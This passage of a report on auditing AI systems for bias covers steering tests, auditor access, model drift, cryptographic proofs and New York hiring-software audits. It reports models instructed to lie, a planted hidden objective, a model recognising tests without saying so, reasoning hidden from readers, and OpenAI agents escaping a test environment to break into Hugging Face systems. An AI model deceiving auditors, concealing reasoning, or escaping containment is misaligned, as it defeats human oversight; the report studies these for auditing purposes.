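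Stating the defendant's race had a large effect in the opposite direction for all four models. Cyberey and colleagues think the black-box tests may disagree with each other because the models often associate a sentence with a different group than its label does. They checked the steering results for loans against a further test, but did not do this for trials. If the prompts in a real system stated each defendant's race, the test that states it would be a better guide to the system's decisions than an artificial change to the activations. Two steering vectors can agree because both capture the same unwanted associations.

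Steering might disturb unrelated parts of the model. To test this, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in credit ratings explained by each of the other features, such as credit history. Steering changed the shares of the most important features by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The method seems fairly precise, at least for loans. But it assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, which isn't true of every concept.

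An auditor who finds bias by steering should therefore try to reproduce it with inputs that the system could actually receive.

### Looking for a planted objective

Another way to test the value of access is to hide something in a model and see who can find it. Samuel Marks and co-authors did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

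The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so this comparison doesn't show which of them it needed. A hidden objective also differs from a gap between groups, which anyone can look for by comparing outcomes. An auditor may not know which questions would expose a hidden objective.

### How much access, data and computing power does an auditor need?

Goyal and colleagues tested how far more data or computing power could make up for limited access to a model. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, and varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had. Access started with the model's final answer, then expanded to include its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, added one at a time from the output back towards the input.

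The first task was to estimate a model's demographic parity gap. A probe has to learn this from models whose gaps are known, so the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each classifier had five inputs and three hidden layers. To create a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for having a gap and penalised others. They trained the probes on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested them on 253 others. An error of 0.04 in the table below means the estimates were off by four percentage points on average.

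The second task was to check whether reported answers were real. In this simulation, a dishonest developer sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a similar input, chosen because it gives the opposite answer. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right.

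For the last two tasks, the table uses the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between groups | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spot false answers | Raises the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
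| Detect lies | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13 to the AUC | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

A gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. The main difficulty is sampling error. With 100 queries split evenly between two groups, a direct comparison of yes-or-no decisions has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, and access to hidden layers does little to reduce it. Seeing raw scores instead of decisions can help more, as it did in Pitsiorlas and colleagues' audits of selection rates.

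Auditors need access to more than the reported decision to spot false answers. Probes given only that decision did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters they had, because a yes or a no looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05, probably because that layer retains the most information about the input. The middle layer added almost nothing.

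Even with full access, the probe's average AUC was about 0.69, so it ranked an honest answer as more suspicious than a false one about 31% of the time, though some combinations of data and probe size did better. The simulated developer handed over the model's real internal activity for the substituted input. A developer who faked this too would be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues argue that faking several consistent layers is more difficult than changing an answer.

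For detecting lies, adding one hidden layer helped probes slightly more than increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000. Probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. The value of access varied between models, however. With only the text of the reply, the AUC was already 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral.

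The probes performed much worse on new types of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type of lie, the probes for two of the models did slightly worse than chance. More data often made the results on new lies worse, and more access did the same for some types, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

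### What small synthetic models leave out

A classifier with five inputs is much simpler than a hiring or credit model, and its artificial data lack the proxies and missing records that make real audits difficult. Goyal and colleagues say their curves don't represent all audits. Their results for large language models cover only lie detection, so the finding that access adds little to an audit of group gaps comes entirely from the small classifiers.

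The figures for estimating gaps are also optimistic. For each combination of resources, they come from the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. The method also learns from more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, which an auditor usually wouldn't have. Goyal and colleagues intend it for researchers studying what auditors need, not for auditors themselves. Other audit methods could make better use of the same access.

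The auditor in the first task knows in advance which two groups to compare. The study doesn't show whether access would help an auditor discover an unexpected subgroup or work out why a gap exists. To remove a gap, a developer may need to know which features or internal signals cause it, even if measuring the gap doesn't require this.

### What interpretability can offer now

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at the AI company Anthropic had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had described a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*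 (2025).

One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for bias audits too, because in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests the models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias.

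One newer technique translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method uncovered cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters to an auditor because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors with this tool could successfully investigate a deliberately misaligned model even without access to that model's training data.

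The descriptions can also reveal traits of a user that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. An auditor could use this to check whether a model has guessed an applicant's gender from a résumé without a name. But to find out whether the guess affected the decision, the auditor would still have to change the signal, either in the text or inside the model. The descriptions also need independent checks, because the training doesn't directly reward truthful ones. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

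Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about understanding models in detail. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't show how a hiring decision depends on thousands of them.

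### The case against giving auditors access

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal information. These risks are real. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used queries alone to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and train imitations. Access to internal activity would give a dishonest auditor more information to exploit. A leak could also harm people whose records are in the training data, and they have no say in whether the company admits an auditor.

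Those who want more access reply that black-box tests can miss serious problems and that a company could prepare its model for the tests it expects. One compromise is to let a few evaluators work inside the company with extensive access, though the company may control what they investigate and publish. The alternative is to have many independent auditors who see less.

Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

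Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over data and computing power as well as access. For example, a lender could keep its model's internals private but let the auditor make thousands of extra queries. Their results suggest that this would be a good exchange for measuring a gap in approval rates, but it would be a bad one if the auditor had reason to doubt the lender's answers. When the auditor saw only the decisions, extra queries did nothing to expose false answers.

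## How long does an audit result stay true?

An audit describes a model on the day of the test. The owner may replace the model a week later, or different people may start to apply. If a lender approves everyone above a fixed income and a recession hits one group's incomes harder than another's, the gap in approval rates can widen even though the model hasn't changed.

A company that rents a language model has even less control, because the provider decides when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit over 13 months to measure how much difference this makes.

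### The same audit a year later

Facchini asked language models to act as investors. Each model read a startup pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. The founders differed only in their names, which signalled gender and one of six origins, and in their universities. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended a less prestigious university in one of the same three countries. Each model judged all 216 founder profiles 25 times per run. The runs, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, made 248,400 calls to the models in total.

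Of the four models in the first audit, Google had shut one down by the second, and Mistral had retired another. A hosting service had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the type of access that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still answered under the same dated name, and its preferences had shifted. The table gives some of them in standard deviations of the amount offered:

| GPT-4.1's preference | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
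|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French over white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| American over Chinese universities | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The prompts were identical, so they can't explain the shift. A joint test of nine such preferences found a significant change between the first two runs (p = 0.005). But no single preference changed significantly once Facchini allowed for the small number of names (36) and for testing nine preferences. The study also can't show whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it ran the model, and the 2025 data don't record which model answered.

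The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, with models from five providers, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, since a degree may be relevant to an investor. The preference suited the study because it was large and common enough for changes in it to be noticeable.

DeepSeek's models show why a replacement needs its own audit. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, offered about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but offered only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts offered to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

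Some of the changes may be ordinary fluctuation. In the five weeks between the last two runs, the preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol's preference had varied almost as much within a single run. Facchini repeated each 2026 run only once, which is not enough to tell how much a model normally varies. If a result can shift that much in five weeks, whatever the reason, a single measurement is a poor guide to the following year.

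### Version records and repeat audits

New York City accepts an audit of hiring software for up to a year. Facchini examined the public documents of the five providers and the hosting service, and found that they promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for one of the audited models, instead of the six months stated in their policies. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its changelog.

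Facchini proposes several remedies. Every response should state which version of the model produced it, so that a regulator can tell which decisions an audit covers. Auditors should run a new audit after events such as a retirement notice or a redirect, rather than on a fixed schedule. They could also test a whole class of models, such as a provider's successive versions, because a bias they share will outlast any one of them.

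Version records are the easiest of these to introduce, and without them nobody can be sure which model an audit described. But a system's behavior can change while its version name stays the same, as GPT-4.1's preferences did. Anthropic's promise to keep named versions fixed doesn't cover its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. An audit triggered by announcements would miss unannounced changes. A company could look for these by running the same test cases every week. The betting test of Chugg and colleagues suits such monitoring because it allows repeated checks.

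Auditing a class of models can show that a bias is widespread. It is less useful for checking a legal limit such as the four-fifths rule, which depends on the size of the gap. In Facchini's data, the direction of the preference was stable but its size varied by a factor of five.

### What can an auditor guarantee about a later model?

Repeated audits only show what has happened so far. An auditor might also want a guarantee about the future, in case the owner changes the model after the audit. Suppose the owner may do this but must keep giving the same answers to the auditor's past queries, which the auditor can check by sending them again. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out what the auditor can guarantee under this rule:

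1. The auditor learns what type of model the owner uses, such as a linear model. The auditor also knows the population and everyone's group, so only the model's decisions are unknown.
2. The auditor sends queries and rules out every model of that type that would have answered differently. The models that remain are called the version space.
3. The auditor calculates the gap in selection rates for each remaining model. The spread is the difference between the largest gap and the smallest.

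If the spread is at most ten percentage points, the midpoint is within five points of the true gap, both for the current model and for any later model of the same type that gives the same answers. If the spread is large, the auditor may still have a good estimate of the current model's gap but can guarantee little about the gap in later models.

Yan and Zhang show with an example that an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a small spread. Suppose a group has 800 members and the owner's type of model can produce any pattern of decisions. The auditor queries 400 members at random, and the model selects 200 of them. This is good evidence that the group's selection rate is close to 50%. But a later model could give the same answers for those 400 members and decide differently about the other 400, so the rate could end up anywhere from 25% to 75%.

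Well-chosen queries can do better if the type of model is restrictive. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender's model approves everyone above some income and rejects everyone else, and the applicants earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. If the model rejects the second applicant and approves the third, the auditor can infer that it rejects the first and approves the fourth.

Yan and Zhang describe a way of choosing queries that needs as few in the worst case as any deterministic method can. Computing those choices is intractable, so they also give an approximation, but it requires training many models. They tested the approximation only with linear models on small datasets. Ajarra and Basu say that their bounds on the number of queries bias probes need answer a question Yan and Zhang left open.

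### When the model can fit any data

Choosing queries carefully brings no benefit if the owner's type of model can reproduce any pattern of decisions. Godinot and colleagues proved that the spread is then

spread = 2 − *q*₁ − *q*₂

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. A spread of 2 means that the gap could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points.

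In an example with four applicants, two men and two women, the auditor queries one man, whom the model selects, and one woman, whom it rejects. The selection rate is then 50% or 100% for men and 0% or 50% for women, depending on the other two decisions. The gap could be 0, 50 or 100 points, so the spread is 1, which matches the formula (2 − ½ − ½). The spread would still be 1 if the auditor had picked the other man or the other woman, or had received different answers, because the decision about one applicant gives no information about the decision about another.

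| Applicants queried | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| One | 150 |
| Two | 100 |
| Three | 50 |
| All four | 0 |

The spread depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, so picking them at random works as well as any other strategy. It shrinks slowly as the auditor queries more people. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, querying 100 of each leaves a spread of 180 points, and reducing it to ten points takes 950 of each. But about 385 people per group are usually enough to detect a ten-point gap in the current model. The theorem limits what an auditor can guarantee about later models and doesn't make the current gap harder to measure.

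An auditor who doesn't know the type of model is in the same position, because any pattern of decisions remains possible. Knowing the type helps only if it rules out some of those patterns.

Most real models can't fit every possible pattern, so Godinot and colleagues tested how the spread changes with a model's capacity, the range of patterns it can fit. They measured capacity from 0 to 1 by how well a type of model could reproduce randomly assigned labels. They tried about 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons (another simple classifier), decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. The data covered 395 school pupils, 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS and 22,268 people in an income dataset. In the main tests, the auditor queried a random 10% of the cases.

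The spread grew with capacity in all three datasets. In the school and income data, it came close to its maximum for the most flexible models. In the COMPAS data, no model's capacity exceeded about 0.2, and the effect was weaker. Dataset size also mattered. Linear models left the auditor with a very small spread in the two larger datasets, but the school data covered only 395 pupils, so even linear models could fit many patterns there and were harder to audit.

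In the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted new cases best had fairly low capacity and a small spread. An owner who only wants the most accurate model may therefore choose one that is easy to audit. But accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, because in most cases the accuracy of the settings with the largest spread was less than one percentage point below the best.

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives a minimum for how far the gap could grow after an audit if the owner can use any model consistent with the recorded answers. Suppose the model selects 50% of 1,000 men and 40% of 1,000 women. By the paper's formula, the gap could grow by at least 80 percentage points after an audit of 100 queries, and by at least 40 after one of 500. These figures assume that the auditor happens to query the people whose answers limit this growth most. With a random sample,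 the gap could grow more.

These are worst cases. A lender whose gap jumped from 10 to 90 points would probably attract attention even without an audit, and might lose money on its loans. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the possible change was always smaller than the theoretical figure, and it shrank as the number of queries grew but didn't disappear.

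### Checking the answers against other evidence

All of these guarantees assume that the auditor saw the behaviour that users see. This assumption can be false even if nobody intends to mislead the auditor. Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A system can also change while researchers are studying it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened during a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook.

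Access to a model's internals can help expose false answers, but auditors without it need other evidence, such as an independent source to compare the answers with. A revised version of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) cites researchers who made such a comparison during the 2024 European Parliament elections and found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what the public saw. The paper proposes a method that works even if the independent source is imperfect. A regulator could, for example, compare a lender's answers with decision letters collected from borrowers, as long as it allowed for how borrowers who volunteer their letters might differ from the rest.

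Auditors can also send the model cases whose correct answers they already know and count its errors, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. If there are more errors than a competent model should make, the auditor has reason to doubt that the answers come from the real system. The auditor can base this limit on the error rates of the best known models for the task.

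In experiments with up to 5,000 cases, this worked well for recognising smiles in celebrity photographs. With enough cases, the auditor would have noticed any attempt to hide a gap. For another facial attribute, and for two models that predicted whether people in Minnesota had jobs, part of the gap could stay hidden however many cases the auditor used. Even without manipulation, models make more errors on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors before suspecting it.

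The method has two further limits. The auditor must keep the cases private, because no such check is reliable if the owner knows what the auditor expects, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved. The method also cannot detect false answers when the correct answers show no gap, because the auditor should then expect to see no gap whether or not the answers are genuine.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding from a model's owner which answers the auditor uses. The owner records the model's decisions on a large set of cases, say 2,000. The auditor then looks up 400 of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that doesn't reveal which entries someone has read. Some of the 400 are check cases, for which the auditor has already verified the model's real answer. If a share *s* of all the answers is false, the probability that at least one of *k* check cases exposes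 this is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With 5% of answers false and 20 check cases, this probability is 64%.

The technique is fast. Looking up one answer took about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte database and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. By the paper's calculation, hiding the auditor's selection often roughly doubles the chance of detecting false answers. That is probably too optimistic, because the calculation uses a number of false answers that would be enough to pass the audit, and the proof doesn't show that a smaller number would fail. In a hate-speech dataset where the smallest group made up 8% of the cases, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 check cases.

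### Proving that the deployed model is the audited one

Cryptography can also tie the audited model to the one that makes later decisions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the two tools this requires. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The owner publishes a code calculated from the model, which reveals nothing about the model but which the owner can't later match with a different one. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove a statement about the model, such as the size of its gap on a set of test cases, without showing the model to anyone. Together they work like this:

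1. The owner publishes a commitment to the model.
2. The auditor supplies test cases, and the owner proves what results the committed model gives on them.
3. After the audit, the owner attaches a proof to each decision that the committed model made it.

If the owner switched to another model, the proofs for the new model's decisions would fail. Luck and colleagues stress that the test cases must be fresh and independent of the model and its training data, because otherwise a certificate may be weak evidence of how the model treats new cases.

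Proving a gap now takes little time, at least in one demonstration. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proved the gap in approval decisions on 32,768 American mortgage applications from 2022, to within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. It split the applications into 32 batches and proved each in less than four seconds, so the whole set would take about two minutes if the proofs ran one after another. But the demonstration covered only one type of model and one task. The cryptography guarantees that the owner did the calculation correctly, but the records can still be wrong. In this case, a special code in the mortgage records distorted the measured gap until the developers found it and corrected the data processing.

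Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving what it answers, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because training takes far more steps and often involves chance. The survey describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the owner commits to the training data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request new tests of the committed data and model, which could help if someone suspects a problem that nobody thought of during the first audit.

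These methods are still some way from routine use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a general framework for such audits, but leaves industry trials and fairness checks on datasets to future work. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues object that cryptographic proofs usually require the owner's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. The alternative is to run the model on secure hardware that certifies which software it is running, but then the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

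A regulator could make cooperation a condition of using a model for loans or hiring. The owner would still need a new commitment and a new audit for every update, including one that fixes a bias. This would burden a provider that updates its models often, but it would give customers the notice of changes that Facchini found missing.

The gap can change even if the model is proven unchanged, because the applicants may be different. The owner would have to keep proving the size of the gap on recent decisions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Olive Franzese and others that does this by checking fairness on the data a model receives while in use.

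## What have audits of hiring software found and missed?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. By November 2024, researchers had found 116 published audits.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. It applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

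The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it every year
- publish a summary with each group's selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of applicants whose group is unknown
- tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it

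The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold. If a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone who sues under them.

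Employers and auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. They can pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. The auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but can't infer missing race data from names and addresses.

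When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But few employers advance exactly half of their applicants, and a gap that looks small at the median can be large near the top. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it selects 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, a ratio of 0.70.

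### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 audits, which came from 44 reports by 11 auditors. It found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software, though the law does not cover all such software.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

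About 75% of the reports used real hiring records, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which the other 9% used. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives every group roughly the same result however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

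Readers of the published audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each published reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these appeared to share some of the same results. This can happen when audits pool data from several employers, but it means the four reports may contain less evidence than they seem to. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

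Under the law, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Suppose a tool selects 70% of a very small group, 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The law's formula gives Black applicants a ratio of 50/70, or 0.71, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An auditor who compares every group with white applicants gets 50/60, or 0.83, which passes. An auditor may have good reason to ignore a very small group, because its selection rate is unreliable, but leaving it out can change whether the tool passes.

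Repeat audits were also hard to follow. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to cover the same period as the first audit, and some employers replaced the old report at the same web address. Without a version number, readers could not tell whether a changed ratio came from a new model, different applicants or a different selection of data.

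### How missing data can turn a pass into a breach

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to report how many of these applicants there were but leaves them out of the impact ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

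*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants (110 of 200). The impact ratio is 0.92, so the tool passes comfortably. Now suppose there are another 100 applicants whose race is unknown. If all of them were Black and rejected, the Black selection rate would be 37% (110 of 300) and, with the white rate unchanged, the impact ratio would be 0.61.

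By this method, 70% of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8, including those that already were. This assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, and the share fell to 28%. In the example, if there are 1,000 white applicants, the milder assumption means that about 17 of the 100 unknown applicants would be Black, and the ratio could not fall below 0.85.

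Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule, because even the milder version assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. But many of the published passes depend on applicants for whom the audit reports only a total.

Employers could easily narrow these limits, because they know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 55 of the 100 in the example, at most 45 of the unknown applicants could be both Black and rejected. The lowest possible Black selection rate would then be 110/245, or 45%, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.61 to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report the selection rate for unknown applicants, but the law doesn't currently require it.

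### Two reassuring studies of pymetrics

The hiring-software company pymetrics is an example of how pooling data can hide problems. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. An employer would probably reject the others without anyone looking at their applications.

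Pymetrics said it corrected each model for bias before use, and two studies supported this claim. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), which pymetrics paid for, Christo Wilson and co-authors inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Two of the paper's eight authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also helped write the second study, in which pymetrics researchers compared selection rates across all applications. They found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

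Neither study showed what happened to the applicants for a particular job. The outside audit checked how pymetrics built a few of its models, but a model that passes during training can still produce a gap between groups when different people apply. The company's own analysis used real applicants but combined all the jobs.

### What the position-by-position audit found

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of nearly 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with pymetrics did not allow the company to edit or veto the research. They first repeated the pooled analysis and got the same reassuring result. They then tested each position separately for adverse impact, meaning a statistically significant breach of the four-fifths rule.

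| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

After the correction, 82 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants showed adverse impact. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the number was 29,320.

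Before the correction, adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 15 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, but in only 5 of 64 sales positions. Combining the positions within each occupation hid adverse impact in every occupation except architecture and engineering, where the combined ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Chance can't easily explain the pattern. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions. The actual number of false alarms may be somewhat higher, because the test compares each group with whichever group did best, which exaggerates random differences. But this exaggeration affects every group, and white applicants had almost no positions with adverse impact.

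Race was unknown for about 60% of applicants, so the 10.6% figure covers only the positions with enough data to test, and those positions may differ from the rest.

Adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a test that predicts job performance if no less discriminatory alternative would work equally well. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well the applicants would have done the jobs or how each employer used the recommendations. Their results also come from one vendor that assessed applicants with games, so they may not apply to software that screens résumés.

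### The arithmetic of pooling

Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap in one of them. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for four jobs, with 250 from each group applying for each job. For three of the jobs, the model selects 60% of both groups. For the fourth, it selects 60% of white applicants but only 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. The pooled Black selection rate is (150 + 150 + 150 + 75)/1,000, or 52.5%. The pooled ratio is 52.5/60, or 0.88, so the audit finds no breach. The model would still pass if it selected only 12% of Black applicants for the fourth job.

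The pymetrics figures follow much the same pattern. In the positions with adverse impact, the 11,513 missing recommendations lower the recommendation rate for Black applicants by 29 percentage points. But these positions account for only 26% of Black applications, so the pooled rate falls by about 7 points. The pooled Black rate would have to be nearly 12 points below the white rate of 58.3% to break the four-fifths rule.

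Pooling can also mislead because different groups apply for different jobs. In this example, the model disadvantages Black applicants for both jobs:

| | Warehouse job | Analyst job | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 200 apply, 80% selected | 800 apply, 40% selected | 48% selected |
| Black applicants | 800 apply, 60% selected | 200 apply, 30% selected | 54% selected |
| Black rate divided by white rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

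The selection rates for each job breach the four-fifths rule, but pooling them makes the model appear to favour Black applicants, because most of them apply for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also cause the opposite error. If the model selects 80% of both groups for the warehouse job and 40% of both for the analyst job, but most Black applicants apply to be analysts, the pooled selection rates are 48% for Black applicants and 72% for the other group. The ratio is 0.67, so an employer that treats both groups alike would appear to break the rule.

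US guidelines on adverse impact apply to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that audits do the same. New York's guidance appears to let auditors merge all the data. Many jobs attract too few applicants for a separate test to reveal anything but a very large gap. An auditor can partly solve this by comparing groups within each job and then averaging the differences. This would expose the problem in the table, but gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out, so the auditor should also publish separate results for the larger jobs.

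### Applicants whom every model rejects

An audit of one tool at one employer also can't show what happens to people who apply elsewhere. A pymetrics applicant's game results remained valid for 330 days, and later models reused them. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was also rejected by the other.

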